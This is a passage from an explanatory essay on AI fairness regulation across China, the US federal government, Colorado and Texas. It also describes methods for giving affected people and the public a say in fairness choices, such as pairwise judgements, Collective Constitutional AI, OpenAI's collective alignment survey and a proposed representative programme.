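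Supporters of this arrangement argue that technical experts can describe measurements in more detail than legislators can, and revise them sooner. Critics can cite Wong's argument that choosing a measure is a political task, and add that companies can send experts to committee meetings more easily than job applicants can. This objection is strongest if the standard favors one measure. If it only requires providers to choose and justify a measure, developers still make the decision.

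China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to take effective steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, generate and optimise models, and provide the service. A provider therefore can't excuse bias because it arose at a different stage. The prohibited grounds include ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health. But the measures don't specify how to detect discrimination or how much is too much, which leaves officials wide discretion. The same article requires content to reflect "core socialist values", so providers have to satisfy the authorities about politics as well as fairness. The measures cover only services offered to the public, which excludes a bank's internal credit model.

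### Federal opposition to the aim

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it US policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. It told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the order, this liability all but forces employers to consider race and racially balance their workforces, when the law should protect individuals.

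Defenders of disparate impact law reply that employers can justify any practice the job requires, and that the law also covers unintended barriers. The second point is important for AI. For example, nobody seems to have meant the hospital software to favour white patients, so a ban on only intentional discrimination would not have covered it. The order's supporters have a point about incentives, though, because a firm that fears a bad ratio may adjust its results to pass, even by levelling down.

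An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Title VII still forbids unjustified disparate impact, and rejected applicants can still sue. In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination case against the maker of widely used screening software. But most applicants can't investigate a hiring model as a federal agency could. In December 2025 the Justice Department also withdrew its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive its funding.

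A second order, issued in July 2025, stops federal agencies from buying language models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The order counts diversity, equity and inclusion among these. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, much as Gemini had done. Agencies may buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

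The guidance that followed is milder than the order's title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to obtain at least the developer's usage policy, its published description of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more may ask about training, system prompts, content filters, bias tests and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

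The guidance therefore covers most of the places where someone can reduce bias in a language model, but it mainly requires disclosure and sets no pass mark for neutrality. Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test, the kind of test Anthropic had published a month earlier. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

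Supporters argue that a government may choose what it buys, and that hidden tuning can make a model inaccurate, as happened with Gemini's pictures. Critics argue that an order that singles out one side's ideas as ideology isn't neutral, and that vendors may drop legitimate corrections to protect their contracts. Much of the order's effect depends on how agencies interpret "ideological", which the guidance largely leaves to them.

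### Colorado and Texas

The president also warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. CT Mirror's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that six months later, states were increasingly regulating it. The president's main example of a bad law was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which he said might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Some bias corrections, such as blurring one group's credit scores, do produce false results, but others, such as removing age bias from hiring records, make a system more accurate.

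Colorado's act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a much narrower replacement. Texas had already adopted a rule close to the federal position.

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | Texas, 2025 act |
|---|---|---|---|
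| Main duty concerning bias | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies | Do not build or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Unequal results without intent | Could count as algorithmic discrimination | Depend on existing law | Not enough alone to prove intent |
| Regular assessments for bias | Required | Not required | Not required |
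| Status in December 2026 | Repealed | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a lender to tell applicants that software will influence its decision. If it refuses someone, it has 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask a person to reconsider, as far as commercially reasonable. These rights would help someone whose income the lender had recorded wrongly, but they do little about a gap between groups, which no single applicant can see and which the lender has no new duty to measure.

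The new act does more to settle who is responsible. If someone proves unlawful discrimination, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. In most cases, neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own conduct. The developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended or advertised.

People who prefer the narrower laws like that they are predictable, because a company can more easily tell whether it has sent a notice than whether it has taken reasonable care. Critics respond that notices come after the harm and that an intent test like Texas's will miss most bias that a model learns from data.

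xAI's lawsuit could delay the start of the new Colorado act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, when the attorney general was preparing a hearing on detailed rules. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a July federal proposal that named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination after the state had repealed it.

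### One correction in Europe and the United States

Suppose a company sells the same résumé-ranking model in Europe and the United States. The company finds that the model ranks applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from others. It then uses records of applicants' ethnicity to retrain the model with a penalty on that gap.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the company to address this bias. The Act already lets the company use data on ethnicity if nothing else would work. It doesn't require the company to add a penalty, but doing so is an obvious way to comply. In the United States, a rejected white applicant could cite the same penalty as evidence of disparate treatment. Current federal policy also opposes using race to avoid liability for disparate impact. If the product is a language model and the buyer is a federal agency, the agency may ask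 which changes the company made to satisfy European rules.

Choosing among models trained without data on ethnicity would reduce the legal risk in America. But European law would still require the company to delete its records on ethnicity once it had corrected the bias, so it would need new data to check the model on next year's applicants.

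## Giving affected people and the public a say

The company with the résumé-ranking model still has to choose which gap to penalise, because neither European nor American law settles that. Pak-Hang Wong argued that such choices need a public procedure. Researchers and companies have tried several, asking people to judge individual cases, rate measures of fairness, or write the principles that a language model learns from.

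### Judging cases

Many people can say whether two particular people deserve the same treatment, though few could say whether they favour a fairness criterion such as equalized odds. Jung and colleagues built a training method on such judgements. A panel member looks at two people and picks one of four answers: both should get the same treatment, the first should do at least as well as the second, the second at least as well as the first, or the model may treat them differently. The learning algorithm still decides who should get a loan or go free, by minimising errors.

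The answers become limits on training. Write P(x) for the model's probability of giving person x the good outcome. Whenever a panel member thinks that person x′ should do at least as well as person x, the model has to satisfy

P(x) − P(x′) ≤ γ + α.

The developer sets a tolerance, γ, that applies to every pair, and α is the amount by which the model exceeds it. Suppose a lender's model gives Ann an 80% chance of a loan and Ben a 50% chance, and 60% of the panel think Ben should do at least as well as Ann. The gap is 30 points, so with a tolerance of 10 points, α is 20 points. The method multiplies α by the share of the panel who hold the view, which gives 12, and averages the results over all the pairs the panel considered. That average must stay below a second limit, η. A judgement that few people share therefore still counts, but for less. Training then works much like the reductions method.

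In their COMPAS trial, 43 undergraduates each considered 50 random pairs of defendants. One pair was a 25-year-old white man with six prior offences and a 29-year-old Black man with ten. The students were asked only whether the two men deserved equal treatment, and didn't know whether either had been rearrested. A student who believed that the police arrest Black people too readily could discount the longer record, which none of the standard measures allows.

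Some students' judgements barely reduced the model's accuracy, while others' made it no better than chance. The number of pairs a student wanted treated equally explained only part of this difference. Among students who picked about 16 pairs, error rates still varied by nearly eight points. When the researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, the most accurate model already satisfied roughly three-quarters of them. But a model that only answers yes or no gives two randomly chosen people the same answer at least half the time, so this figure shows less agreement than it suggests.

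The trial shows that the method can turn people's judgements into a working model, but since the students were not defendants, it can't show whether defendants would accept the result. Jung and colleagues warn against using the trial's results to change COMPAS.

In the *WeBuildAI* project, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people who had a stake in how a charity distributes surplus food. The charity's volunteers carry the food from donors to organisations that feed people. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation, and the nearest one is often not the neediest. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of how they would choose. They could compare pairs of possible recipients and let software learn their priorities, or write a scoring rule themselves.

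For each donation, every participant's model then ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place. If five models ranked a pantry, a school and a shelter, for example, each model's first choice would get two points and its second choice would get one.

| Ranking | Models | Points for pantry | Points for school | Points for shelter |
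|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry, school, shelter | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| School, shelter, pantry | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Most models put the pantry first, but the school wins because nobody ranked it last. The participants also chose how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the largest share.

Lee and colleagues found that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had, sending more of it to poorer areas without lengthening journeys. Taking part also made people more aware of how algorithms work and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. These results are encouraging, but the setting was favourable because the charity wanted help, the participants broadly shared its purpose, and nobody stood to make money from a particular answer. A bank's shareholders and the people it refuses have less in common than these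 participants did.

### Rating measures of fairness

Surveys reach more people but use simpler questions. In *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024) tested how job applicants react to different fairness measures. They recruited 575 full-time US workers online, although their tables cover only 557. Each participant imagined applying for a job and read a notice that algorithms would screen the applications. All four versions of the notice included a promise of "inclusive and fair recruiting practices", and three added an explanation.

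| What the notice added | Fairness of the procedure (1 to 5) | Interest in applying (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.35 | 2.86 |
| The algorithms ignore protected attributes | 3.57 | 2.97 |
| Black and white applicants get interviews at similar rates | 3.31 | 2.76 |
| Qualified Black and white applicants get interviews at similar rates | 3.39 | 2.81 |

People rated ignoring protected attributes as the fairest procedure. They rated it about a fifth of a point higher than the plain notice, a modest difference but unlikely to be due to chance. The difference came mainly from women and non-binary people, and men's ratings showed no clear effect. Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair* describes the same experiment, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. In it, researcher Yakov Bart suggests that companies consider this approach.

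The evidence that people dislike the other two measures is much weaker. Readers of the demographic parity notice were not significantly more likely than readers of the plain one to think that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes, and the equal opportunity notice had the same problem. Many participants may not have noticed what they were meant to judge. Morse and colleagues also conclude that the equal opportunity notice made the system seem less fair than the plain notice did, but its average rating was slightly higher (3.39 versus 3.35). Their statistical coding seems to compare each notice with the average of all four, which would explain the discrepancy.

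The popular option, fairness through unawareness, often fails because proxies for protected attributes remain, as Morse and colleagues acknowledge. A company that did no more than follow Bart's suggestion could therefore seem fairer to applicants while treating them the same as before.

The preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Some people may object to a decision that takes their race into account whatever its effect on the totals, and US law takes a similar view of many such decisions. Others may assume that a blind algorithm can't discriminate, and would probably change their minds if somebody explained proxies. The experiment can't separate the two groups, because the notice told readers that blindness ensures equal treatment. A better survey would explain proxies and then ask again. It could also offer the option of searching among models trained without protected attributes, which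 partly satisfies both sides.

Averages can also hide disagreement between the groups that a measure is meant to protect. Morse and colleagues summarise a 2018 survey by Smith in which 45% of Black respondents, but only 25% of white respondents, thought it fair to judge people's finances with an algorithm that used data on their characteristics and behaviour. For parole decisions, 61% of Black respondents and 49% of white respondents called a similar system unfair. Views on fairness therefore depend on the decision and on who is asked, so a single national preference for one measure is hard to defend.

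### Writing a model's principles

A language model has no single decision for people to judge, so companies have asked them about its general behaviour. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against a list of written principles, called a constitution, and its choices serve as ratings in post-training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if the public wrote the constitution.

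Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.

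To combine the votes, software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2.

Suppose that 80% of participants are in group 1, and that 95% of them support a statement that only 40% of group 2 supports. Overall support is 84%, but the score is 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). The lowest score to make the list was about 0.72, so a statement with only 40% support in the smaller group would not have made it. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful."

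About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model had a lower bias score on BBQ, the stereotype test, in all nine categories, including race, age and disability. The two models did about equally well in mathematics (85.6% for the public's and 85.2% for Anthropic's) and general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%).

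This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public's principles reduce bias, because the researchers trained only one model on each constitution and a model can lower its BBQ score by declining to choose. The model trained on the public's constitution declined more often on a separate set of political questions, although it was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

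Anthropic adopted little of the result directly. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company announced a new 84-page constitution. Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that it aims to instil good judgement instead of a list of rules. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) describes helping to write it as an Anthropic employee. The company has also asked far more people a broader question, what they want from AI. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries answered. Many wanted more time for life outside work, which gives little guidance on treating groups fairly.

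For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI looked for places where the public disagreed with its existing rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, with high agreement on fairness and objectivity and more disagreement about political and sexual content. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public views, since OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences.

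Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main results.

| What participants supported | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Clarified that the rules allow it |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
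| Erotica for consenting adults | Put off, pending more research and product work |

The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether the changes matched what they meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment as one way the public can influence the rules.

### Consultation without power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", in which projects claim credit for involving people without giving them influence. They also point out that people already take part in machine learning as unrecognised workers, by labelling data or correcting a system's mistakes, and asking these workers a few more questions does not give them control.

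Two cases give this objection some support. OpenAI kept the final decision and refused what many participants wanted. Amsterdam continued with its welfare model after the city's Participation Council called for an end to it. But an organiser can have good reasons to refuse. Someone who ranks four answers to a single request has no reason to consider how millions of targeted political messages would affect an election, and people outside the survey would bear that harm.

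A better test of good faith is whether the organiser says in advance what participants can change, then explains each refusal to them. OpenAI published its refusals and reasons, which is more than most companies do. But it had not promised to accept any changes, and it acknowledges that changes to its most basic rules were the least likely to succeed. WeBuildAI gave its participants more power because it used their models in every recommendation.

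### Samples, framing and minorities

None of these groups fully represented the people affected. Jung and colleagues asked students. OpenAI required people to read English. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. Larger and better samples would help, but even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 adults would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. For a bail or benefits system, the people with the most relevant experience are a small minority of the public, so organisers have to look for them deliberately.

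Organisers also influence the answers through the questions. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They argue that these probably made little difference among 275 statements, which is plausible, since participants wrote most of the rest. Their other choices, such as limiting the public's constitution to 95 ideas to match Anthropic's, may have had more effect. They published the data and their reasons, so others can at least check what a different limit would have changed.

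An organiser is least likely to ask whether the system should exist. Amsterdam's council answered that question anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises US states to start with it, before they discuss how to use a system. An independent organiser would also help. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her subject is how fast AI should advance, but an assembly on fairness would benefit from the same independence.

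*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when the person using it voted against them. But any single set of principles, including one that a company writes alone, also applies to users who disagree with it. Collective Constitutional AI also protects minorities more than an ordinary vote would, because it multiplies the groups' agreement rates.

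However, the larger group has the same protection, so a minority can block a rule that would hurt it but can't secure one it needs without the larger group's support. If everyone in the smaller group wants a principle and only 60% of the larger group agrees, the score is 0.6 and the principle fails. The groups were also based on voting patterns, not race or religion, so a small ethnic group could be spread across both and have no veto. OpenAI raises the possibility of giving language models several sets of defaults for people with different values. That could work for a chatbot's tone or its handling of politics, but not for hiring, because applicants for the same job can't each choose the rule that ranks them.

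### Representatives in the places where decisions happen

*The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists in June, proposes a more permanent role for the people whom AI systems judge. It is modeled on the use of patient representatives at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded a say in how researchers tested drugs. By 1993, the first patient representative had joined an FDA advisory committee, and the agency now has more than 200. They advise on which results a trial should measure, how much risk is acceptable and what information a label should include for patients.

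Lenhart sees close parallels in AI. Representatives could advise on acceptable error rates, which metrics to use, what counts as an AI incident and how people can contest a decision. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, would consult them before purchasing systems for decisions in areas such as jobs or housing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would include them when it drafts standards for particular uses, and Congress could write the role into new laws. For hiring software, agencies might recruit representatives through job centres and libraries.

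This plan answers several of the objections better than a survey does. Representatives would receive training, and as temporary government employees they could be paid, so taking part would not depend on having spare time and money. They would also be involved before the government bought the system, when it could still change the target or reject the product. The FDA's experience suggests they might raise questions the experts had missed. Lenhart responds to the question of how a few people can speak for a whole community by saying that representation is always difficult, and that patient representatives often belong to wider networks whose experiences they can pass on.

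The comparison with medicine has limits, some of which Lenhart acknowledges. Patients usually know that they are taking a drug, but a job applicant may not know that software scored them, so representatives would be harder to find. Patients who advise the FDA have also complained that they can't tell whether their advice changed anything, and the representatives Lenhart proposes would also only advise. She wants any pilot to measure the representatives' effect on final decisions.

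Another difference, which may matter more for fairness, is that people with the same disease mostly want the same thing from a drug, whereas applicants compete for the same jobs and loans. A representative of the lender's group B might want a lower threshold that a representative of group A would oppose. Consulting both would let the people choosing a measure hear from those it would disadvantage, but someone would still have to decide between their positions.
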